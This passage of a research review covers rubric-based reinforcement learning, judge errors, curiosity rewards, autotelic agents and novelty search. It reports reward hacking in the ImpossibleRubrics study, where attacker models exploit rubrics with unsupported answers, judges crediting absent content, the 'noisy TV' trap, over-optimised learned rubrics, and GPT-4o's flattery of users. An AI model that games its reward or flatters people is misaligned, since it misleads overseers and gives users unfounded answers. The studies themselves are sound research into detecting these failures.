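The interval of 100 steps came from a separate experiment, in which the team trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. The models improved on their criterion throughout, but their stories as a whole got better only until about step 100 and then got worse.

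With both changes, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's output 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. GPT-5.2, rather than people, compared the trained model with the one trained on a fixed rubric, and it chose the new method's stories 71.4% of the time.

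The team also trained a model on health conversations, with 13 general criteria plus a new criterion every 50 steps. The table separates the effects of the two changes. The story column gives the win rate against the original model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The health columns give the improvement over the original model on all of HealthBench and on the part where several medical professionals approved each criterion.

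| Training method | Stories | HealthBench | Approved criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, ordinary scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Separate rubric for each question | not reported | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| New criteria over time, ordinary scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| New criteria over time, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

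For stories, nearly all of the gain came from pairwise comparison. Adding criteria over time made little difference with ordinary scores but added about four points to pairwise comparison. For health questions, most of the gain came from adding criteria over time. Motwani and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because a judge can reliably score a criterion such as "lists the side effects" on its own, but needs a second story for comparison to judge how coherent a plot is. Legal work may resemble stories. Chen and colleagues report a study in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with experts' ranking of legal answers, compared with 0.91 for pairwise comparison.

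The 13 criteria behind the health result came partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model trained on a summary of the test's standards. A hospital with different standards would have to write its own list and might see a smaller gain.

### A schedule that somebody set beforehand

Although the curriculum changes how the model is scored during training, it is itself an objective fixed in advance, with a scoring rule that includes the step number. The team wrote all 13 criteria, set the interval and the weights, and froze the judge before training on the full curriculum began. The model could not bring forward the criterion about originality. The curriculum's better result therefore does not show that learning needs less to be settled in advance than Lipton supposed.

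The experiment suggests that any one criterion is a good guide for only a limited time. Switching criteria after 100 steps resembles stopping early, except that training continues on a new criterion. The order of the criteria seems not to matter much. The original order ran from basics to style, like a writing course, but three random orders did at least as well, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Those rates span about seven points, more than the four points that new criteria added to pairwise comparison, so the story results alone are weak evidence that a changing objective is better, though the health results are stronger.

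Pairwise comparison also makes the objective relative. It scores each story only against the seven others in its group, so a story that is average now will win less often as the model improves. But the judge still gets the same questions and has the same biases. If it favors long sentences, the story with longer sentences will still tend to win.

Other methods let the criteria depend on what the learner does. OnlineRubrics, described by Chen and colleagues, compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model during training and writes new criteria from the differences. DR Tulu, a system for research reports, adds rules against tricks that the model has started to use. In EvoLM, a single model learns to write both the answers and the rubrics. Nobody can list these systems' criteria beforehand, but people still choose the procedure that produces them and the test of whether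 a new criterion is good. RLCER, for instance, selects criteria that correlate with correct answers, which it can do only on problems with known answers.

One theoretical argument for letting criteria vary is a proof, cited by Chen and colleagues, that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward has no correlation with the rubric's score. The proof rules out a universal checklist, but it does not show that a particular rubric is bad for a particular task, because the true reward in the proof may represent preferences that nobody holds. New criteria also help only if something makes them better than the old ones.

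### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the honest response is that the question cannot be answered. They assembled 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion that the documents don't support. One task is to give the probability, as a single percentage to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention, so they give no basis for any number.

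A model first wrote a rubric from the question and documents. Another model, the attacker, read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A judge scored the attacker's answer and an honest one. A checker then compared the attacker's answer with a previously prepared certificate of what the evidence allows. The rubric counted as exploited if the attacker's answer broke the certificate's rules and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

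On the ivermectin question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. This treated a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

For each model that wrote rubrics, the table shows the share that were exploited. The harder set has 45 tasks that at least two of three reference models had failed, so its rates are high by design.

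| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

When the team based rubrics on the certificates, the attacker exploited none of the 45 harder tasks. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less, lowering the exploitation rate on these tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5.

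The exact percentages are not very reliable, however, because they depend heavily on which model checks the attacks against the certificates. Qin and colleagues kept the same set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only that model. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The experiment also used an attacker that could read the rubric, whereas a model in training usually sees only its rewards. Such a model would have to find the same loophole by trial and error, though reinforcement learning does search for whatever earns reward.

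The same danger arises when the goal itself is unsettled. The patient who cannot rank her two options has not decided what to do about her leg, and a good doctor would say so. If a rubric gives points for a clear recommendation, a model that invents a preference for her will outscore one that leaves the question open.

### Credit for content that is not there

Even a sensible rubric works only if the judge applies it correctly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit for asking.

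To find out how common this was, they took 1,000 responses to which a judge had given credit and had another model delete everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic remarks were deleted, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. So deleting the relevant content made the judges less likely to give credit, but they still gave it in most cases.

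Such errors matter more under GRPO than in a school exam, because each reward also changes the group's average. Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.55, so the answer that scored 0.6 has an advantage of 0.05 and training makes it more likely. If the judge gave it 0.2 of that score for something it never said, its correct score is 0.4, the average is 0.5 and its advantage is −0.1, so training should have made it less likely. When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench with each of these judges, the reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric.

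To fix this, they have the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content, and they use only the lowest of the three scores. They also added a check that depends less on the judge's opinion. A small model reads only the answer and tries to respond to multiple-choice questions about the relevant facts, which it can do only if the answer contains them. After each stage of training, the system may also clarify a loosely worded criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", but it must keep the meaning of the original rubric.

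Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gain was only about 3 points. A larger gain on PubMedQA is roughly what one would expect from a method that checks whether the facts are present, because the facts in PubMedQA are easy to test for.

### Judges that prefer model prose to expert prose

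Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found a problem with the judges' taste. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from good academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the original sections. Depending on the pairing, they preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. They preferred it in every comparison when they used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section.

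This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics made judges agree more often with practitioners. But the worse answers in their test were good answers they had deliberately altered. A checklist works well for catching omissions and errors, but much less well for recognising why an expert left something out. Li and colleagues found that the generated rubrics listed the claims and results a section ought to contain, so the rubrics favoured sections that restated the whole paper. The human authors lost marks for details they had omitted on purpose.

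The team then tried to learn better rubrics from the experts' writing. One model wrote rubrics from a set of instructions, and another proposed revisions to those instructions after reading cases where the rubrics had ranked a model's text above the expert's. After several rounds, the average score on held-back papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the experts' text and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's text. The new rubrics gave less weight to coverage and more to economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

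Li and colleagues have some evidence that these rubrics measure quality and don't just detect signs of human authorship. Human writing outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers they judged to be well written, but by only 0.37 for poor ones. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the learned rubrics, blind readers preferred its academic sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. However, the readers were the researchers themselves, and the samples were small. On Wikipedia articles, where the judge used in training was probably too weak, the model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where human writing scores 10.

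Learned rubrics can also be over-optimised. After one round of training on academic sections, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human level of 10. On the next set of rubrics, which the team had written to catch the model's remaining faults, it scored 7.0, below the untrained model's 10.4. A second round of training reversed most of that drop.

Li and colleagues had to choose whose writing counted as good, though they did not have to define good writing. They used selected academic papers, fiction by winners of the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and highly rated Wikipedia articles. Few people would object to those choices. No comparable collection exists for doctors' letters to patients, so a hospital using the method would first have to decide which of its doctors write the best ones.

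## Giving a learner a rule for choosing goals instead of a goal

Rubrics, reward models and prompts all start from something people want. A different approach is to give the learner a rule for finding its own goals. Children seem to find goals in something like this way when they play. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, had 38 four- and five-year-olds fetch things, once as a favour and once as a game. In one room, some pencils stood in a cup within easy reach and others hung on a wall, most too high to reach without stretching or jumping. In the other, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet.

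When an adult asked for help, 31 of the 38 children took the easy pencil or walked straight to the box. When the adult suggested a game, 25 chose a harder way, such as jumping for a pencil or following the spiral. The difference was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children chose the harder way in the game and none did when helping, but it was not statistically significant for the pencils alone (13 of 19 against 7). The playing children added a constraint and then worked efficiently within it. All 13 who went for the pencil on the wall reached straight up, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral.

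The adults had named the target and laid out the spiral, so the experiment is better evidence that children invent constraints than that they invent whole goals. A few children did go further, including one who walked round the spiral five times and another who walked it backwards. To build a machine that behaves like this, an engineer needs a computable rule for choosing goals.

### Rewards for surprise

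The oldest such rule uses an intrinsic reward, one computed from the learner's own state rather than from an outside task. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and receives a reward equal to the model's error. As a place becomes familiar, the model predicts it better and the reward shrinks, so the agent moves on. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a review of his own work, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates his first version of this rule to 1990.

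In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended, but with one version of the method they still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to avoid losing.

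In a few games the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and points often coincide. Hospitals aren't designed that way, so we have no particular reason to expect an agent that seeks surprises there to give good care.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error also has a well-known flaw, which is that the agent can get stuck watching something random. Suppose a pixel on a television is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. Anything learnable may start with the same error, but that error falls towards zero as the agent learns. The television eventually gives more reward than everything else, so the agent stays in front of it. When Burda and colleagues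 put a television that the agent could control into a simulated maze, learning slowed drastically. Real robots can get stuck in other ways. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls the television problem reward hacking, since the agent collects the reward for exploring without exploring. One fix it discusses is to base the reward on changes in the error. Turning towards the television then earns a reward, but turning away brings a penalty of about the same size, so the agent gains nothing by staying.

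### Rewards for learning

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its model's predictions instead of for their error. The random pixel then gives no reward on average, because the model's error in predicting it never falls. A dark room also gives no reward, because there is nothing left to learn. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example in which red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn and blue boxes contain noise. The agent can learn to open the next red box before it has seen what is inside.

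Improvement is harder to measure than error. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.9 when it predicts how a person will respond to its sounds, and 0.2 when it predicts how a toy will move in its gripper. If it switches from the first activity to the second, its error falls by 0.7 even though it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for any fall in error could collect a lot of reward by switching back and forth.

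Oudeyer and colleagues measure progress separately for each kind of activity. Their robot stores every experience, at first in a single region. When a region holds too many, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. Progress in a region is the fall in its average error over roughly the last 15 predictions made there. The robot usually takes the action with the highest expected progress. On a baby's play mat, a real robot began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those it could not learn.

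A recent experiment suggests that how progress is measured matters a great deal. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same 200-pixel image, while the squares in the other half showed new noise on every visit. After the agents had moved around the grid for 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang tested how well the agents' world models could predict the fixed images.

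| What earned the reward | Final error on the fixed images |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares that the agent had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the agent's position, as judged by a network | 2.22 |
| Error above an estimated minimum | 1.86 |
| Error above the true minimum | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought out errors had learned essentially nothing about the fixed images. Rewarding one-step improvement worked much better, but still not as well as moving at random, because a single before-and-after comparison is very noisy. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how low the error on each square can go, and rewards only the error above that level. Moving at random is hard to beat on a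 grid with no obstacles, and they have not yet tested the method in a more complex environment.

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define learning progress as improvement on "some pre-defined objective function" and note that its usefulness depends on the choice of function. For a language model, that function would normally be the loss on next-word prediction. If a world model were scored on its average error per pixel, every pixel would count equally, as it did for the autoencoder.

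### Rewards that evolve

Designers can also let a search procedure choose the reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish between the reward an agent learns from during its life and its fitness, a score for the whole life that the agent never sees. In their first experiment, agents lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which an agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but an agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

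The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. In the best one, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, although the fitness score did not count thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents drank often and ate too little.

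The second experiment produced behaviour that looked like play. Food was inside boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not increase its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Agents with that reward practised on empty boxes, and when food appeared they started eating almost immediately.

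Singh and colleagues still wrote the fitness function themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) does without one. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it, pass a slightly altered copy to their children, and die of hunger or old age. The designers set the rules for birth and death, but no central procedure scores the agents and selects the best. Any reward function that keeps agents alive and reproducing can spread.

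Engineers can also train a reward or loss function by gradient descent. An inner learner trains on the current loss function, and an outer procedure adjusts that function so that the inner learner does better. This improvement has to be measured separately, because a loss that was zero for every answer would make any inner learner look perfect. As Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions*, these methods therefore usually tie the learned loss to performance on an outside task. For example, researchers simulating cooperation have evolved a reward network that all the agents in a group share, and scored the network on the group's total return. The researchers still chose the group's total return as the objective, even though nobody wrote the reward that the agents learned from.

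### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent has a single reward that leads it to different places, while an autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") picks one goal at a time from many possible goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, defines autotelic agents as ones that generate their own goals and learning signals.

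*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) lists three parts of an agent that chooses its own goals: a distribution from which it draws a goal at the start of each attempt, a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a reward function that checks whether the agent has reached the goal. What happens after the agent draws a goal is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so Colas and colleagues' survey leaves it out.

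The agent can choose only goals that its designers have given it a way to represent. If a goal is a position for a robot's hand, the robot can decide to reach the top shelf but not to make a patient comfortable. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) call the representation of goals "of paramount importance" in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*. An agent can represent far more goals if they are stated as sentences, but the reward function must then determine whether "the patient is comfortable" is true, the same measurement problem a hospital already had.

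### Gershman's theory of where objectives come from

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, proposes a two-level rule for how an agent picks and pursues goals. On the lower level, the agent pursues its current goal by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal state and 0 otherwise. On the upper level, it chooses the goal using a "subjective function", an objective that depends on the agent's own condition, including what it has already learned.

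The upper level cannot simply maximise value, because the agent would pick the nearest easy goal again and again. It needs a rule under which a goal loses its appeal once the agent has mastered it. Gershman's candidate is expected prediction error. This is an error about reward, not about what the agent will see next. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ be the rewards at successive steps, and e₀, e₁, e₂ the agent's estimates of how much each state is worth. The prediction error at the first step is:

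error₀ = r₀ + γe₁ − e₀

It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. Expected prediction error is the average of the discounted sum, error₀ + γ × error₁ + γ² × error₂ and so on. Written out, the first three terms are:

- error₀ = r₀ + γe₁ − e₀
- γ × error₁ = γr₁ + γ²e₂ − γe₁
- γ² × error₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³e₃ − γ²e₂

When these are added, γe₁ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²e₂. Every later estimate cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − e₀. The average of the rewards in that expression is the true value of the starting state, so:

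expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the errors accumulate.

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of reaching a goal at 0.5, the real chance is 0.8, and there is no discounting. Halfway there, its estimate rises to 0.7. If it succeeds, its errors are +0.2 and +0.3, totalling 0.5. If it fails, they are +0.2 and −0.7, totalling −0.5. It succeeds 80% of the time, so the average total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. This equals the real chance minus the first estimate, 0.8 − 0.5, because the halfway estimate of 0.7 cancels out.

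| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable and underrated | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mastered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Known to be out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The agent picks the first goal, improves its estimate, and then stops choosing that goal. It doesn't get stuck on noisy goals, because good and bad surprises cancel out on average. It also avoids goals that are likely to turn out worse than expected, which an agent attracted to every kind of error would not do.

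An agent that drops whatever it has mastered would be unsuitable for work such as surgery, which requires repeating mastered skills. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, which equals the true value minus (1 − α) times the estimated value, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the mastered goal scores 0.4 instead of 0. The designer has to choose α, which determines how much a reliable success counts relative to a new one.

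Gershman argues that the rule is hard to game. An agent that declared every state wonderful would come to expect wonderful states, and its surprises would disappear. Learning slowly on purpose would produce more surprises but would also lower the rewards the agent earned. This defence holds only if the agent can't directly control its estimates. If it could hold an estimate at 0.5 while succeeding 80% of the time, it would keep scoring 0.3 indefinitely.

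He also connects the theory to human psychology. In a gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness followed their recent prediction errors. People also often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. Gershman similarly suggests that the playing children chose jumping and spirals because the outcome was less predictable and taught them more about their own abilities. This explains a first lap of the spiral better than a fifth, when there was presumably little left to learn. Chu and Schulz doubt that building skills explains all such play, since children make things hard for themselves even when they already have the physical skills involved.

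Gershman acknowledges that the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm", and that nobody knows how well it would work with a vast number of goals. A basic difficulty is that the agent does not know a goal's true value. If it did, its estimate would be correct, and the difference between the two would be zero. It has to predict which goals will turn out to be more valuable than it estimated, probably from the kinds of goals that have done so before.

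### Search that ignores the target

Novelty search has an objective but does not use it to guide the search. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It is a form of evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies some of them with small random changes. Evolutionary search normally copies the candidates closest to the objective, but novelty search copies those that behave most differently from what the search has already produced.

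To evolve a robot that can get through a maze, the program runs each candidate and records its behaviour, for example the point where it stops. An archive stores behaviours from earlier generations. The program gives each candidate a novelty score, copies the candidates with the highest scores, adds new behaviours to the archive, and starts again. It stops when a robot happens to reach the exit. *NOVELEAT*, a student project that combined novelty search with an ordinary objective, gives the formula for the score:

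novelty = (1/k) × [distance to the nearest recorded behaviour + … + distance to the k-th nearest]

With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 metres from its nearest recorded neighbours scores 1.3. One that stops 5, 6 and 7 metres from its neighbours scores 6, and it leaves more descendants even if it is further from the exit.

Suppose a maze has a dead end 2 metres from the exit, while the real route first leads 9 metres away from it. If the objective is to finish close to the exit, robots in the dead end score higher than robots that have only started along the real route, so the population gathers in the dead end. Researchers call an objective deceptive when it leads a search away from its own solution. Under novelty search, the first robots to reach the dead end score well, but the search soon records many behaviours there, and then only robots that go somewhere else are novel. Lehman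 and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that novelty search significantly outperformed search guided by the objective, both in a deceptive maze and in evolving a two-legged walker.

The result depends on how the experimenter measures difference. A maze has a limited number of stopping points, so a search that keeps finding new ones will probably reach the exit. If the program compared wheel movements instead of stopping points, robots could keep producing new behavior by twitching in one corner.

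Later methods, known as quality-diversity algorithms, bring back a score but use it only to compare similar solutions. The best-known of them, MAP-Elites, divides solutions into a grid by features that the designer picks, and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. For the design of a house, the grid might have cost on one side and number of rooms on the other, with each cell holding the design that is cheapest to heat. A client who, like Simon's, discovers what she wants by looking at plans could choose from the whole grid. The grid would not help her if she turned out to care most about the view, because neither its features nor the score includes it.

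### Do ambitious objectives mislead?

Stanley and Lehman later made a much broader claim, most fully in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that an objective works for modest aims but misleads for ambitious ones, because the steps that lead to a great discovery rarely resemble it. Their favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and where one line of pictures led to a convincing skull. When the researchers had a program evolve pictures by their similarity to images like this one, the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors had not looked like skulls, and people had kept them because they found them interesting for other reasons, so a better measure of similarity would not have helped the program recognise them.

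This is good evidence that similarity to a target can be a poor guide, but weaker evidence that dropping the target is a good way to reach it, because the researchers picked the skull from everything visitors had already made. Someone who had gone to the site wanting a skull might never have got one. A hospital that needs a treatment for one disease is in the same position, and it cannot accept an interesting treatment for another disease instead.

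Even the evolutionary algorithms most focused on divergence soon run out of new things to find in their search space, according to an article on open-endedness published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher. Nothing yet built has matched the inventiveness of natural evolution.

The recent history of AI can support either side. Systems trained directly on the final result have achieved many ambitious goals, such as winning at Go. Conversation fits Stanley and Lehman's view better, since the largest step towards it came from predicting text, which few people would have picked as a measure of good conversation. But developers then used demonstrations and human comparisons to turn text predictors into useful assistants. A reasonable compromise is to explore widely until someone can measure progress towards the goal, and then to optimise.

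### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

Distance between behaviours is a crude measure of how interesting they are, because a program can make endless trivial variations on the same task. OMNI, a framework from 2023, instead uses a language model to choose which task an agent should learn next. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what people find worthwhile, so it can reject a task such as moving the same cup one centimetre further. In a 2024 extension, the language model writes the code for new tasks, including the check for success.

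Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. OMNI in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next, and an artificial agent with different knowledge and a different way of learning may make its best progress on something else. A language model also cannot inspect itself to find what it is close to understanding. In fields that people have not yet explored, its judgement may do little to help distinguish promising directions from dead ends.

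They would rather predict an agent's future progress from its past progress. In their theory, learning means finding a shorter description of the data, and a breakthrough is a sudden drop in the length of the shortest description found so far. They prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. If the chance of another breakthrough halved with each unit of waiting, it would be below one in a thousand after ten units. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer supported the theory. A system that chooses its own training data needs a guide like this, because language models trained carelessly on their own output get worse, a failure known as model collapse.

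Coding agents that improve themselves rely on an explicit score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of versions of a coding agent, lets one version rewrite its own code, and tests the result on software benchmarks. Like novelty search, it also keeps versions that are not the best, because they may lead to better ones. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced the same year, language models propose changes to a program, but the user must supply code that scores each new version. Both systems can therefore improve only at work that a program can score. OMNI chooses tasks without a benchmark, but its agent still needs a test of success for each one.

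### The regress argument

In each of these methods, the learner or the search determines something that a designer would otherwise have specified, but each method also has a part that the learner or the search cannot change.

| Method | What it settles for itself | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning progress | Where to explore | What the model predicts, and how to score its errors |
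| Evolved rewards | What the agent finds rewarding | A fitness function, or the rules of birth and death |
| Autotelic agents | The next goal | The form that goals can take, and the test of success |
| Gershman's two levels | The next goal | Expected prediction error, and the set of possible goals |
| Novelty search | Which behaviours to build on | The measure of difference |
| Quality-diversity search | A collection of solutions | The features of the grid, and the score within each cell |
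| OMNI | The next task | The language model that judges interest |
| Self-improving coding agents | Their own code | The benchmark |

A sceptic can argue more generally that an agent that chooses its own goals still has one fixed objective. Suppose an agent on a grid of 900 squares chooses which square to aim for. We can treat its position, current goal and value estimates as its state, and choosing a new goal as another action. If the reward at each step is the prediction error for the current goal, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function, and only the state changes when the agent changes its goal. The same construction would work if the agent could also choose its rule for choosing goals. Gershman accepts this, writing that any two-level problem of his kind can be expressed as a "flat" one with a larger state.

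He keeps the two levels partly because they make learning easier. With the goal fixed, the agent has 900 positions to consider. The flat version has 900 × 900 = 810,000 combinations of position and goal, not counting the value estimates.

The argument is right that an agent that chooses its own goals still needs an objective fixed in advance. The rule for expected prediction error is set before training starts and the agent cannot change it, although the rule's scores depend on what the agent has learned. Lipton's single number now measures the choice of goals instead of performance on a given goal.

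But the designer can write the rule for choosing goals without knowing which goals the agent will choose. Gershman's rule is the same for a robot in a maze and a robot in a kitchen, whereas a rubric for medical advice has to include medical knowledge. These methods still fix something in advance, but they fix much less about the task. The drawback is that the rule contains no information about what people want from the agent, so a medical robot that followed it might learn a lot of anatomy without ever treating a patient.

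Rewriting the rule as a single objective also proves little about the agent, because any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of one reward. Armstrong and Mindermann demonstrated this with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. A single objective explains something only if it is much simpler than the behaviour, or if a training procedure actually used it. The rule for choosing goals doesn't have to maximise anything either. An autotelic agent may draw its goals at random, and nobody wrote a fitness function for the simulation of birth and death. One could call survival the objective there, but only in the sense that evolution has one.

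For people, it is hard to say what the higher objective would be. Gershman contrasts choosing where to look for food with deciding to have a baby, which can change what a person finds rewarding. The dialysis patient's treatment had a similar effect. Her changing preferences can easily be added to the state, but that does not determine which of them the reward should be based on.

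## How well AI performs where success has no agreed measure

In an essay for KDnuggets, Lipton predicted that AI might "remain confined to more isolated, low-level pattern recognition problems" until people turned goals like good medical care into formal objectives. The chatbots of 2016 could not hold a conversation as well as an average ten-year-old, and Lipton suspected that working effectively towards hazy goals might be the most remarkable human ability.

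### Conversation, assistants and medicine

Lipton was most clearly wrong about conversation. In 2025, two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published an experiment in which people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, participants took it for the person 73% of the time. Nobody had to decide first whether a good speaker should be kind, informative or entertaining, because a model that predicts text can copy people who already had such aims. But the experiment measures only whether people can tell the difference. GPT-4o flattered its users, and a chatbot could do the same and still pass, so what counts as good conversation is still an open question.

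AI personal assistants have a more mixed record. Pu and colleagues found that agents that did well with complete instructions failed more than half of the same tasks when a detail was missing and they could not ask about it. The instructions people give human assistants usually leave out details too.

In medicine, the way people judge AI has changed along with what it can do. In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from the records of intensive-care patients to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The designers answered Lipton's question about a doctor's objective by choosing the reward themselves, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The reward was therefore the same for a patient who went home healthy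 and one who went home on dialysis.

Developers of conversational medical systems mostly rely on doctors' judgements, as HealthBench does with its thousands of criteria. A 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering nearly 40,000 visits, compared such judgements with what happened to patients. Some clinicians had an assistant built on an OpenAI model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, among clinicians with the assistant. But patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

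### Comparing checkable and open-ended work

AI has improved at work that nobody can check automatically, but perhaps more slowly than at work that a program can score. Motwani and colleagues write that this gap has widened as developers do more reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They cite another paper but give no figures. The gap would be hard to measure because the two kinds of work have no common scale. If a model went from solving 50% of a set of maths problems to solving 90%, and from winning 50% of story comparisons against a rival to winning 70%, nobody could say which improvement was larger.

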